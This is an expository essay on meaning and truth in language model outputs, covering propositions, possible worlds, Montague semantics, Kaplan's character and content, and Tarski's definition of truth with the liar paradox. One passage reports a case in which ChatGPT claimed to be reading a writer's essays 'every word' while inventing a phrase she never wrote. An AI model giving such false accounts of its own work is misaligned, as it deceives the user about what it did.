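# Meaning and truth in the analysis of language model outputs: sentences, propositions and disquotation

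## Sentences, propositions, worlds and truth values

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Any sentence in that text raises two questions: what it means, and whether what it means is true. Logicians and philosophers of language have kept these questions apart for more than a century, and recent writing on language models takes the distinction from them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) cites the logician Richard Montague and the philosopher Fred Dretske on the mapping from language to content, and the logician Alfred Tarski and the philosopher W. V. Quine on the care needed in moving between a sentence and what it is about. Quine, however, rejected the notion of content that Montague's work relies on. A one-word answer is enough to introduce most of the basic terms that make such disagreements easier to follow.

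### The answer "Paris"

Someone types "What is the capital of France?" and a model outputs "Paris". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes how the program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program then samples one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

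When a language model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris", its output is a string, a sequence of characters identified by its form alone. Floridi and colleagues use this example and point out that "Paris", taken by itself, is only five letters. Syntactically, the string is a proper noun, and nothing in its grammar connects it with France or with capitals. A reader uses the question to make that connection and arrives at the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. A proposition is the content of a declarative sentence, and the move from string to proposition is the interpretation step. Only after this step is there something with a truth value, because the proposition is true or false depending on how the world is, and in this case it is true.

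The same string, with the same grammar, can express different propositions in answer to different questions. In answer to "What is the capital of Italy?", "Paris" expresses the false proposition that Paris is the capital of Italy. In answer to "Which Trojan prince carried off Helen?", it refers to a person instead of a city. Different strings can also express the same proposition. A reader of Chinese can get the right answer to the original question from 巴黎, which has no letters in common with "Paris".

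"Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" are the stock example of two strings with one content. An English speaker who utters the first and a German speaker who utters the second have said the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), people who believe in propositions take this literally and hold that there is some non-linguistic thing that both speakers said.

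One string can also have two contents, sometimes because of its grammar. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026), a survey of research on language about language, prints the old joke "One morning I shot an elephant in my pajamas" with brackets that make "an elephant in my pajamas" a single phrase, so that the elephant is in the pajamas. If "in my pajamas" is attached to the shooting instead, the hunter is wearing them. The two readings differ in both syntactic form and the proposition expressed.

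The same sentence, with the same grammar, can also express different propositions in different contexts. "I am hungry" expresses a different proposition for each person who utters it. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two layers of meaning in words like "I". The first, which he called character, is a fixed rule, roughly that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The second is content, which the rule determines in a given context and which goes into the proposition. "Paris" as an answer behaves a little like this, although the missing material comes from the previous question and no single word in the answer requires it.

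Different propositions can have the same truth value, but on the usual view, which relativists about truth reject, two sentences that express the same proposition cannot differ in truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) supports the usual view by observing that it seems incoherent to say that two people believe the world to be exactly the same way but only one of them is right. On this view, a proposition and a state of the world together determine a truth value, but a string has to be interpreted before it has one.

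### Possible worlds and truth conditions

Logicians use possible worlds to make talk about "states of the world" more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces them with the example of a woman working at her desk. Her room is part of a house, the house is part of a city, and so on, up to a situation that includes every other, which is the actual world. Things could have gone differently, in large ways and small, and each complete way they could have gone is another possible world. In some of these worlds, Lyon is the capital of France.

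Possible-worlds semantics identifies a proposition with the set of worlds in which it holds. An equivalent version treats it as a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". If *P* is the set of worlds where Paris is the capital of France, and *w\** is the actual world, then the proposition that Paris is the capital of France is true exactly when *w\** ∈ *P*, that is, when the actual world is a member of the set.

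Suppose the only things that could vary were whether the capital of France is Paris or Lyon and whether snow is white or grey. There would then be four possible worlds. "Paris is the capital of France" is true in two of them, and "Snow is white" is true in a different pair. The actual world is in both sets, so both sentences are true, but they express different propositions because the sets differ.

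The truth condition of a sentence is what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true, whether or not it is like that. The truth value of the sentence depends on whether the world meets that condition. Any competent reader of English knows what would make "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" true, but nobody knows whether it is true. Understanding the sentence requires knowing its truth condition but not its truth value. Similarly, one can understand the phrase "the tallest man" without knowing who he is.

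The German logician Gottlob Frege had drawn a similar distinction by 1892, well before anyone built a semantics on possible worlds. For Frege, a sentence expresses a thought and refers to a truth value. A thought in this sense is a content that many people can share, not an event in someone's head. He called the advance from the thought to its truth value "judgment". Schüle applies this scheme to language models.

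The usual argument that a theory of meaning needs more than truth values comes from sentences about belief. "Barack Obama was the president of the United States" and "John Key was the prime minister of New Zealand" are both true. If a sentence's meaning were just its truth value, swapping one for the other after "Mary believes that" could not change whether the whole sentence is true. But Mary may believe the first and never have heard of John Key, so what she believes must be more specific than a truth value.

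### Truth value and truth condition are different things to separate from meaning

"Meaning is separate from truth" can express two claims, and readers often slide from one to the other.

The claim that a sentence's meaning differs from its truth value is much weaker than the claim that its meaning differs from its truth conditions. The star example establishes the first claim, which is accepted in every theory that works with propositions. The second is incompatible with possible-worlds semantics, where a proposition is the set of worlds in which the sentence is true. A possible-worlds theorist can consistently hold that someone may know what a sentence means without knowing whether it is true, and that knowing what it means is knowing when it would be true. Distinguishing a model's output from the truth of that output therefore does not support the idea that meaning has nothing to do with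 truth.

Many philosophers think that meaning is finer-grained than truth conditions for a different reason. "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true in every possible world, so possible-worlds semantics assigns them the same proposition, the set of all possible worlds. It also assigns that proposition to "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings". This seems wrong, especially in reports of belief, because a child can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 and have no view about primes. It also creates a problem for grading a model's answers. If a model is asked to state Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes and outputs "2 + 2 = 4", it has, on this account, expressed exactly the proposition requested.

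On the main rival account, propositions have parts. If the proposition about bachelors contains the property of being a bachelor and the proposition about brothers does not, the two are different even though they are true in the same possible worlds. Defenders of the worlds approach have other repairs, such as adding impossible worlds, including one where 2 + 2 = 4 but there are only finitely many primes. The problem matters little for "Paris", since some other city is the capital in many possible worlds, but it matters a good deal for mathematical output, where truth in the same worlds is a poor test of whether two sentences make the same claim.

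### Truth-bearers, use and mention

Philosophers use the neutral term "truth-bearer" for whatever can be true or false. The usual candidates are sentences, beliefs and propositions. In a case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions*, Smith sees rain in London and thinks "It is raining". Ramirez, in Madrid, remembers yesterday's forecast and thinks the same words under a clear sky. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so the words alone cannot be what is true or false. For those who accept propositions, it is primarily propositions that are true or false, and a sentence is true only because it expresses a true proposition.

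A standard reply to the argument that "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" must share some third thing compares them to two red objects. Both objects are red, but it does not follow that a further entity, redness, exists to which each is related. Likewise, two sentences might mean the same without there being a meaning that they both have. The reply seems fair, but it shows only that sameness of meaning does not prove that propositions exist, and leaves open whether they are useful. Tarski and Quine applied "true" to sentences. Even on this approach, a bare string cannot be called true, because a sentence is true only relative to a language, and often to a speaker and an occasion.

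The remaining distinction is between use and mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with "Jim went to Paris", which uses a name to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to talk about the name itself. Substitution is a test for the difference. Replacing "Paris" with "the capital of France" leaves "Paris is on the Seine" true, but the same replacement inside the quotation marks of "'Paris' has five letters" makes that sentence false. Tarski's pattern "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" mentions a sentence on the left and uses it on the right, and disquotation is the step from left to right.

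People who test language models constantly move between sentences and the propositions they express, often without harm. A script that marks an answer correct when it contains the string "Paris" checks only the letters. It would reject 巴黎, which is Chinese for Paris, and accept "The capital is certainly not Paris." Prompts differ in a related way. "What is the capital of France?" is a question about France, while "Tell me a joke" is a request for a kind of text. Schneider and Anastasopoulos therefore count the joke request as metalinguistic, meaning that it refers to language or communication.

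### Mistakes the separation is meant to prevent

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić (2026) analyse the conversation at length in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. ChatGPT praised the essays extravagantly but vaguely, which made Guinzburg suspicious. When she asked whether it was really reading them, the output was "I am actually reading them—every word", followed by a phrase about Instagram that was supposedly hers. She had not written that phrase, and the program had not retrieved the text of the essays.

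When a program's output is grammatical, coherent and answers the question asked, readers interpret it without effort and can easily overlook that they have done so. They may then credit the program with a grasp of what the words say. Floridi and colleagues trace much of the apparent knowledge of language models to this confusion between strings and meanings. Stone and Stojnić think the outputs do have their ordinary meanings, but they distinguish whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" expresses a true proposition when Claude outputs it from whether Claude itself means anything by it, and they set the second question aside.

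The opposite mistake is to dismiss a false output as meaningless. Guinzburg caught the invented phrase by comparing the output's description of her essay with the essay itself, which she could do only because the output had content. Stone and Stojnić make the general point that faulting an output as a "hallucination", in the sense of plausible but incorrect supporting information, already treats it as meaningful. Calling an output meaningful is not praise. Some philosophers do hold that model outputs are meaningless, including Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that language models lack the required intentions, which would count against the correct answer "Paris" just as much as against the invented phrase.

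A supported output is often treated as true, but it can be false. Floridi and colleagues use "hallucination" in a different sense, for an output that the available evidence does not warrant. They note that an output can be free of hallucination in this sense and still not be true, because the human sources may be wrong. For example, if a model is given an atlas from 1985 and asked for the capital of Nigeria, the atlas fully supports "Lagos", which has been false since the government moved to Abuja in 1991. A model that ignored the atlas and correctly guessed "Abuja" would be hallucinating by this definition.

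## Montague: meaning as a proposition, truth as its value at a world

Richard Montague (1930–1971), a logician at the University of California, Los Angeles, came late to the study of English. In 1964 he and his colleague Donald Kalish told readers of their logic textbook that a systematic exploration of the language would be "extremely laborious or impossible", and that they would not find it rewarding. Three years later, at a symposium in Amsterdam, he argued that parts of English could be treated as precisely as the standard languages of logic. *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language* (Caponigro 2026) traces the change to a seminar he taught in Amsterdam early in 1966, on books by Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The seminar seems to have left him feeling that he could do better than either of them.

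Montague's results appear in "English as a Formal Language" (1970), "Universal Grammar" (1970) and "The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English" (1973), the last published two years after his death. "Universal Grammar" opens with the claim that there is no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. A logician who invents a language uses finitely many rules to specify what each of its infinitely many formulas means. If English works the same way, finitely many rules can assign a proposition to each of its declarative sentences.

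### Compositionality

People can understand an unlimited number of sentences they have never met before, so they cannot have learned the meanings one at a time. The usual explanation is that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the grammar that joins them, determine the meaning of the whole. This is called the principle of compositionality. In *Formal Semantics*, Partee (2011) explains how Montague formulated this principle algebraically.

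An algebra is a set together with some operations on it. In the algebra of syntax, the set contains expressions, and the operations build longer expressions out of shorter ones. In the algebra of meanings, the set contains meanings, and there is one operation for each operation of the syntax. Suppose *F* is a grammatical rule that joins expressions *a* and *b*, and *G* is the semantic operation paired with it. An assignment of meanings *h* then has to satisfy

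*h*(*F*(*a*, *b*)) = *G*(*h*(*a*), *h*(*b*)).

Interpreting a compound expression must give the same meaning as interpreting its parts and then combining their meanings. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way a homomorphism.

Montague observes that once someone has fixed the meanings of the basic words and the semantic operations, exactly one homomorphism extends those meanings to the rest of the language, so nobody has to decide separately what a new sentence means. Compositionality also requires that if two expressions have the same meaning, swapping one for the other never changes the meaning of a larger expression that contains them.

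Montague's mapping applies to expressions with brackets and other marks that record how the grammar built them. Ordinary English strings get their meanings indirectly, through a separate relation that connects them to these expressions. A string is ambiguous if this relation connects it to two or more expressions with different meanings.

### Types, extensions and intensions

The operations work only if meanings can combine. Partee credits Frege with solving this by treating some expressions as standing for functions and others as supplying the inputs. "Happy" stands for a function that takes a person and returns a truth value, and "John" supplies the person.

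Montague sorted the possible inputs and outputs into types. The basic types are *e*, for entities, and *t*, for truth values. If σ and τ are types, then ⟨σ, τ⟩ is the type of functions from things of type σ to things of type τ. "Happy" has type ⟨*e*, *t*⟩. A function of this type amounts to the set of things for which it returns "true". For every type τ there is also a type ⟨*s*, τ⟩, whose members are functions from possible worlds to things of type τ.

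An expression's extension at a world is what it stands for there. Its intension is the function that takes each world to the expression's extension at that world.

| Expression | Extension at a world | Intension |
|---|---|---|
| "the capital of France" | a city | a function from worlds to cities |
| "is an input" | a set of things | a function from worlds to sets |
| "Light is an input" | a truth value | a function from worlds to truth values, which is a proposition |

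Some verbs need intensions for expressions smaller than a sentence. Montague uses the example of Jones, who seeks a horse that speaks. Neither speaking horses nor unicorns exist, so "speaking horse" and "unicorn" have the same extension in the actual world, the empty set. If "seeks" combined with extensions, anyone looking for a speaking horse would also be looking for a unicorn. If it combines with intensions, the two searches can differ, because some worlds contain speaking horses and no unicorns, which gives the phrases different intensions. Montague believed this was the first reasonable treatment of such verbs in print.

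Montague also gave "Jones" and "every man" the same type. Each stands for a function from properties to truth values, and the function for "every man" returns "true" when every man has the property. This let a single rule handle "Jones runs" and "every man runs", which logic textbooks translate into formulas with different shapes. He covered only small fragments of English. The 1973 paper has only the determiners "a", "the" and "every", and Partee found pages in his archive with failed attempts at other determiners and at plurals.

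### An example with four worlds

This example shows the calculation using two sentences about photosynthesis, "Light is an input" (*L*) and "Soil is an input" (*S*), and four possible worlds, *w1* to *w4*. The intension of "is an input" gives the set {light, soil} at *w1*, {light} at *w2*, {soil} at *w3*, and the empty set at *w4*. At every world, "light" stands for light and "soil" stands for soil.

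The proposition that *L* expresses is the set of worlds where light is in the extension of "is an input". Those worlds are *w1* and *w2*, so *L* = {*w1*, *w2*}. Soil is in the extension at *w1* and *w3*, so *S* = {*w1*, *w3*}.

The words "not", "and" and "or" need semantic operations of their own. "Not" takes a set of worlds to its complement, which is every world outside it. "And" takes two sets to their intersection, the worlds in both. "Or" takes two sets to their union, the worlds in at least one. Then:

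- not *S* = {*w1*, *w2*, *w3*, *w4*} − {*w1*, *w3*} = {*w2*, *w4*}
- *L* and not *S* = {*w1*, *w2*} ∩ {*w2*, *w4*} = {*w2*}
- *L* or *S* = {*w1*, *w2*} ∪ {*w1*, *w3*} = {*w1*, *w2*, *w3*}

This completes the analysis of meaning. None of it depends on which world is actual, so someone with no idea whether plants use light or soil could have done it. To evaluate truth, we add the information that *w2* is actual and check whether *w2* is a member of each set.

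| Sentence | Proposition | *w1* | *w2* (actual) | *w3* | *w4* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | {*w1*, *w2*} | true | **true** | false | false |
| *S* | {*w1*, *w3*} | true | **false** | true | false |
| not *S* | {*w2*, *w4*} | false | **true** | false | true |
| *L* and not *S* | {*w2*} | false | **true** | false | false |
| *L* or *S* | {*w1*, *w2*, *w3*} | true | **true** | true | false |

"Not *S*", "*L* and not *S*" and "*L* or *S*" express three different propositions, but all three are true at *w2*. If *w3* were the actual world, only "*L* or *S*" of the three would be true, but every set in the table would be the same.

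Entailment also depends on meaning alone. "*L* and not *S*" entails "*L* or *S*", because {*w2*} is a subset of {*w1*, *w2*, *w3*}. "*L* or *S*" does not entail *L*, because at *w3* "*L* or *S*" is true and *L* is false. One can therefore check whether two statements contradict each other, or whether a conclusion follows from its premises, without knowing whether any of them is true.

For "not", "and" and "or" alone, we don't need the sets to get the right truth values. *S* is false at *w2*, so "not *S*" is true there, whatever the value of *S* at other worlds. For "necessarily", the truth values at *w2* are not enough. "Not *S*" and "*S* or not *S*" are both true at *w2*, but "Necessarily, *S* or not *S*" is true and "Necessarily, not *S*" is false. A rule that used only the truth values at *w2* would give the same result for both, since it would start from the same value. A rule that uses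 the sets can give different results, because the set for "*S* or not *S*" contains all four worlds and the set for "not *S*" contains only two.

### A theory of truth as the goal of semantics

In October 1968 Montague gave a talk in Milan directly after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who was building a theory of meaning for English on Tarski's definition of truth. In his opening remarks, which Caponigro reproduces, Montague agreed with Davidson that a theory of truth was "the basic goal of serious linguistics", then corrected himself, saying he wanted a theory of the more general notion of truth under an arbitrary interpretation. In the version he published in "English as a Formal Language", quoted by Harris (2017) in *The History and Prehistory of Natural-Language Semantics*, he calls this the basic goal of "serious syntax and semantics". In a footnote to "Universal Grammar", he writes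 that the basic aims of semantics are to characterize the notion of a true sentence under a given interpretation and that of entailment.

Montague can still be cited as an authority for keeping meaning and truth apart, because his concern is truth "under an arbitrary interpretation". An interpretation assigns meanings to the basic words of a language. In "Universal Grammar", a model is an interpretation together with a world and a context that count as actual. Montague's definition of a true sentence covers every model without singling out the one that matches our own world. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* likewise describes the theory as concerning properties of the language rather than any particular situation, including the real world.

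Montague wanted the more general notion in order to define logical entailment. In the four-world example, only the world changed, and "light" and "soil" kept their meanings. Logical entailment is stricter because it must hold even when the meanings of such words change. Sentence *A* logically entails sentence *B* if *B* is true in every model in which *A* is true. Models can differ in how they interpret ordinary words like "light", but "and" and "not" keep their usual meanings. "*L* and not *S*" logically entails "*L* or *S*", because the second is true whenever the first is, whatever "light" and "soil" mean.

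Montague distinguishes the meaning of a sentence from its truth value but not from its truth condition. In the example, {*w2*, *w4*} is both the proposition that "not *S*" expresses and its truth condition. Partee says that linguists in the 1960s found talk of truth puzzling because they took it to mean actual truth, which they rightly thought irrelevant to semantics. Truth conditions are relevant, however, and the logician Max Cresswell later based what he called the "Most Certain Principle" on them. According to this principle, we may not know what meanings are, but two sentences differ in meaning if we can imagine a situation in which one is true and the other false.

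### Necessary truths

Under Cresswell's principle, two sentences differ in meaning if one is true and the other false. Possible-worlds semantics adds the converse, that sentences true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. "2 + 2 = 4" and Euclid's theorem about primes therefore express the same proposition, since both are true in every world.

Given compositionality, the same problem affects belief reports. If "believes" takes the proposition after "that" as its input, the input is the same set of possible worlds for every theorem of arithmetic, so believing one theorem would mean believing them all. Mathematical falsehoods raise the same problem, because "2 + 2 = 5" and "There are finitely many primes" both express the empty set.

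The possible-worlds account also removes the boundary between meaning and truth evaluation for mathematical sentences. Mathematicians understood Fermat's last theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it. On this account, the theorem expresses the set of all worlds if it is true and the empty set if it is false, so anyone who knew which proposition it expressed would have known whether it was true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepts something close to this, and holds that people in such cases don't know which proposition the sentence expresses. His view is consistent, but it implies that Wiles's proof was a discovery about what some words express rather than about numbers, which is hard to believe.

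Montague had seen the problem, and the general theory in "Universal Grammar" can avoid it. Logical equivalence there depends only on the points that a logically possible model can treat as actual. Synonymy depends on all points of reference, which may include some "unactualizable" ones where logical words behave abnormally. If the example had a fifth, unactualizable point at which "*S* or not *S*" fails and "*L* or not *L*" holds, the two sentences would still be logically equivalent, but they would differ in meaning, and a person could believe one without believing the other. Montague himself thought it best and most elegant to let logically equivalent sentences replace each other everywhere, including in belief reports. He offered the alternative to show that this choice was optional.

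The more popular remedy is structured propositions, which have parts. Harris lists several versions, including complexes of objects and properties, which he traces to Bertrand Russell, and complexes of ways of thinking about objects, which he traces to Frege. Both are compatible with the algebra, because Montague's general definition of an interpretation does not specify what meanings are and requires only that they combine in a way that matches the grammar.

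Structured propositions can draw too many distinctions. "*L* and *S*" and "*S* and *L*" both express {*w1*} in the four-world example, which seems right, but their parts are in a different order, so they may count as two structured propositions. Someone grading a model's mathematical answers needs an account that draws more distinctions than sets of worlds but fewer than structured propositions.

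### Sentences that need a context

Montague's *Pragmatics and Intensional Logic* gives the example "Caesar will die", which is neither true nor false until someone specifies the time of utterance. It was true in 50 BC and is false today. A direct mapping from sentences to propositions cannot be right for sentences like this, and they are common because most sentences have a tense.

The reply is to give the mapping a second input. In "Universal Grammar" the meaning of a sentence is a function of a possible world and a context of use, and Montague reserves "sense" for functions of a world alone. A sentence's meaning in his theory is therefore not strictly a proposition, but it yields one when the context is fixed. Suppose someone says "It is an input". If the conversation is about light, the sentence expresses {*w1*, *w2*}, and if it is about soil, {*w1*, *w3*}. At *w2* the sentence is true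 in the first conversation and false in the second.

Entailment can also depend on context. "I am hungry", said by Jones to Smith, entails "Thou art hungry", said by Smith to Jones on the same occasion, though neither sentence entails the other if one speaker utters both. Montague therefore defines entailment both between sentences and between pairs of a sentence and a point of reference, where a point of reference consists of a world and a context.

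David Kaplan distinguishes character from content by taking the two inputs in order, first the context and then the world. The order matters for a sentence like "I am here now". Whoever says it says something true, but not a necessary truth, because they could have been somewhere else. A theory that always changes the world and context together can represent the sentence as true whenever anyone uses it, but not the possibility that the speaker was somewhere else.

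This works well for "I". Harris argues that it works much less well for "this" and "that", which can refer to almost anything the speaker intends, or for "every beer", which in practice means every beer in the fridge or at the party. No list of contextual features fixed in advance seems to cover all such cases. Some philosophers have concluded that the words of a sentence only constrain which proposition a speaker can express with it. Even "Light is an input" depends on context, so the four-world example had to specify that the process was photosynthesis. The interpretation step therefore takes both a string and a context.

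### What a speaker knows

The philosopher Ernest Lepore argued in 1983 that semantics built on models leaves out what a speaker knows when they understand a sentence. A theory like Montague's implies that "Barnaby is lissom" is true in any model if and only if the thing the model assigns to "Barnaby" belongs to the set it assigns to "lissom". A person can know this without knowing what "lissom" means, so knowing how the sentence's truth varies from model to model is not enough to know what it means.

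Montague's allies had themselves made a similar complaint about their rivals. Linguists in the 1960s described meanings by translating English into a notation of semantic features, which the philosopher David Lewis called "Markerese". Lewis objected, in a passage Partee quotes, that one could know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing the conditions under which the sentence would be true.

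The obvious reply is to specify the intended interpretation. If we add that "lissom" applies, at each world, to the things that are supple and graceful there, the theory states what a speaker of English knows. Lepore can answer that this information comes entirely from the addition, which uses English words to say what other English words apply to, and that this is Davidson's method. He seems to be right. The four-world example became informative only when the text stated, in English, that "is an input" applies to light at *w2*. But the objection counts only against someone who expects the algebra to supply the meanings of individual words, and Montague's stated aims were truth and entailment. Given the meanings of the words, the rules still determine what the sentences mean. They don't explain how the words get their meanings, which is a question for metasemantics.

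### Whether sentences have truth conditions at all

Paul Pietroski, a philosopher of language influenced by Chomsky, accepts the compositional structure but doubts that it delivers truth conditions. In *The Character of Natural Language Semantics*, he argues from ordinary sentences. "Unicycles have wheels" seems true, but "Jim's unicycle has wheels" is false, even if Jim's unicycle is normal. "Cars have wheels" and "Jim's car has wheels" are both true if Jim's car is normal. "Beavers build dams" is true, but "Dams are built by beavers" is false, because people build most dams. Yet "Beavers built this dam" and "This dam was built by beavers" are true in the same circumstances, so the passive alone cannot explain the difference.

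A defender of truth conditions can reply to each pair. "Beavers build dams" generalizes about beavers, while "Dams are built by beavers" generalizes about dams, so the first can be true even if typical dams are not built by beavers. Replacing "dams" with "this dam" removes the generalization about dams, and with it the source of the difference. Some linguists hold that a plural like "wheels" is neutral about number and that listeners infer "more than one" from the speaker's choice of words. On that view, "Jim's unicycle has wheels" is literally true but misleading.

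Each of these answers is plausible on its own. Pietroski concedes that clever theorists may be able to explain particular examples, but he worries that the explanations will not form a system. He compares "Poems are written by fools like me" with "Mountains are climbed by fools like me". The first requires fools to have written every poem, while the second allows for unclimbed mountains and requires only that fools climbed the rest. One rule would cover both sentences if it said that fools write whatever poems get written and climb whatever mountains get climbed. But the same rule would make "Dams are built by beavers" equivalent to "Dams that are built are built by beavers", which Pietroski judges to be weaker.

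His alternative keeps almost all of the machinery. Each sentence still has one of two values, determined by the values of its parts, but he calls these values 1 and 0 and does not assume that a sentence with the value 1 is true. Its truth also depends on how reasonable speakers would use it, which he doubts any theory can capture. As he puts it, "People refer to things, words don't." Harris makes a different criticism, that Montague and Davidson took over tools earlier logicians had designed for languages made up entirely of declarative sentences, and that these tools fit English badly. A chatbot's "Shall I continue?" is meaningful but has no truth value at any world. "It was Fido that ate the pancakes" asserts that Fido did it and takes for granted that somebody did, and a single truth condition doesn't distinguish the two.

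A gardener would probably call "Soil is an input" true, since most plants take up minerals from soil, while a biochemist describing photosynthesis would call it false. On Kaplan's approach, the context determines which process the speaker means, and the sentence then expresses an ordinary proposition. Pietroski could accept this and still deny that a theory of meaning can predict it. In that case, getting from a string to something true or false requires facts about how people use the sentence as well as the rules of the language.

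## Tarski and Quine: truth as a property of sentences

Montague's rules assign a sentence a proposition, and the sentence is true or false depending on whether that proposition holds in a given world. Alfred Tarski had defined truth in the early 1930s without mentioning propositions. He explained the definition to philosophers in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944), and Quine later argued that philosophers should do without propositions. If they can, we can distinguish what a model's sentence means from whether it is true without assuming that propositions exist.

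### Why Tarski chose sentences

Tarski chose declarative sentences from among the usual truth-bearers. He passed over propositions because philosophers had argued at length about what "proposition" means and, as far as he could see, had never made it clear. He did not deny that propositions exist, and he allowed that someone might later extend his notion of truth to other things.

Under Tarski's definition, a sentence is true only in a particular language. "10 + 10 = 100" is true in binary notation, where it means that two plus two is four, and false in decimal. Anyone applying the definition must therefore first settle which language a string is in.

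### The T-schema as a test

Tarski wanted to capture Aristotle's idea that a true statement says of what is that it is. He thought modern versions such as "agreement with reality" were less clear, and he mentions a survey that seems to support him. Only 15% of the people questioned agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, but 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

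The T-schema generalizes the snow example:

X is true if and only if *p*.

We get an instance by replacing *p* with a sentence of the language and X with a name of that sentence. The name can be a quotation, but Tarski also names "snow is white" by spelling it out, as the sentence whose first word consists of the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd letters of the alphabet, and so on. Using that name makes it clear that the left side of the instance is about a sentence rather than snow.

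Tarski used the T-schema to test definitions of truth. A definition of "true" for a language is adequate if every instance of the schema for that language follows from it. He called each instance a partial definition because it covers only one sentence. Readers often mistake the schema itself for his definition, but it is not a sentence, since X and *p* only mark places for other expressions.

If a language had only two sentences, "Light is an input" and "Soil is an input", we could define truth for it with a list. A sentence would be true if and only if either it is "Light is an input" and light is an input, or it is "Soil is an input" and soil is an input. This definition meets Tarski's requirement because it implies both instances of the schema. But most languages have infinitely many sentences, so we can't list them all.

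Any two definitions that pass the test for the same language apply to exactly the same sentences. For some languages, though, no definition can pass it.

### The liar

Suppose the only sentence on a card is "The sentence on the card is not true." Tarski's example identified the sentence by page and line number, but the argument is the same.

1. By the T-schema, "The sentence on the card is not true" is true if and only if the sentence on the card is not true.
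2. Anyone who reads the card can see that the sentence on the card is "The sentence on the card is not true."
3. Since these are the same sentence, we can replace the quotation in step 1 with "the sentence on the card". The result is that the sentence on the card is true if and only if the sentence on the card is not true.

Step 3 is a contradiction. Tarski thought it would be a serious mistake to treat this as a joke, because apparently harmless premises had led to a false conclusion, so at least one of them had to be rejected.

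Tarski found two assumptions essential to the paradox. The first is that the language is what he calls semantically closed, meaning that it has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and that speakers can assert every instance of the T-schema in it. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. Reading the card is not essential, as an example from Quine's *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) shows. Quine puts the words "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" after a quotation of themselves. Following the instruction in the resulting sentence produces that same sentence, so it amounts to a statement of its own falsehood.

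Tarski kept the logic and gave up semantically closed languages. He distinguished the object language, whose sentences we want to call true or false, from the metalanguage, in which we define "true" for them. The metalanguage must contain names for the object language's sentences, as well as those sentences or translations of them, because they appear on the right side of the schema. It must also be logically stronger than the object language, or the liar paradox returns. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a further metalanguage, and so on without end. Quine preferred a single language with numbered predicates. "True₀" works for sentences that contain no truth predicate, "true₁" works for sentences that contain at most "true₀", and the numbering continues without end.

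Tarski did not claim to have defined truth for English, because English contains its own word "true". He thought the question of whether English is consistent had no exact meaning, because nobody has specified exactly which strings are English sentences. Most sentences a language model outputs, such as those about bridges, dates or drug doses, do not mention truth, so the word causes no problem for them. It does cause a problem when an answer includes the sentence "Everything in this answer is true". If all the other sentences in the answer are true, the T-schema is consistent with this one being true and with its being false.

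### A definition for a small language

Here is a definition of the kind Tarski constructed, for a language with two names ("light" and "soil"), two predicates ("is an input" and "is a substance"), the words "not", "and" and "every", and one variable, *x*. "Input" means an input to photosynthesis, as in the example with four worlds. Suppose "every" ranges over only light, soil and water. Water has no name in this language.

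If the language had no "every", we could define truth directly. "Not *A*" would be true if and only if *A* was not true, and "(*A* and *B*)" would be true if and only if *A* and *B* were both true. But removing "every *x*" from "every *x*: *x* is an input" leaves "*x* is an input", which is neither true nor false. Tarski therefore first defined satisfaction, a relation between objects and such expressions. Water satisfies "*x* is an input" because water is an input.

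Let *t* be "light", "soil" or "*x*". "Light" stands for light and "soil" for soil, and "*x*" stands for whatever object *o* we are considering. Then:

- *o* satisfies "*t* is an input" if and only if the thing *t* stands for is an input.
- *o* satisfies "*t* is a substance" if and only if the thing *t* stands for is a substance.
- *o* satisfies "not *A*" if and only if *o* does not satisfy *A*.
- *o* satisfies "(*A* and *B*)" if and only if *o* satisfies *A* and *o* satisfies *B*.
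- *o* satisfies "every *x*: *A*" if and only if every object satisfies *A*.

A sentence is an expression with no free variables, and it is true if and only if every object satisfies it. The choice of object makes no difference for "Light is an input", so either every object satisfies it or none does. A single object is enough when the language has one variable, but a language with more variables needs an assignment of an object to each.

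The sentence "every *x*: not (*x* is an input and *x* is a substance)" means that nothing is both an input and a substance. The table lists what each object satisfies.

| Object | "*x* is an input" | "*x* is a substance" | "(*x* is an input and *x* is a substance)" | "not (*x* is an input and *x* is a substance)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | yes | no | no | yes |
| soil | no | yes | no | yes |
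| water | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The sentence is false because of water. If we had defined "every" by substituting each name for *x*, we would have checked only light and soil and wrongly called the sentence true.

The definition also has to pass Tarski's test. For this sentence the derivation goes:

- "every *x*: not (*x* is an input and *x* is a substance)" is true
- if and only if every object satisfies "every *x*: not (*x* is an input and *x* is a substance)"
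- if and only if every object satisfies "not (*x* is an input and *x* is a substance)"
- if and only if no object satisfies "(*x* is an input and *x* is a substance)"
- if and only if no object is both an input and a substance.

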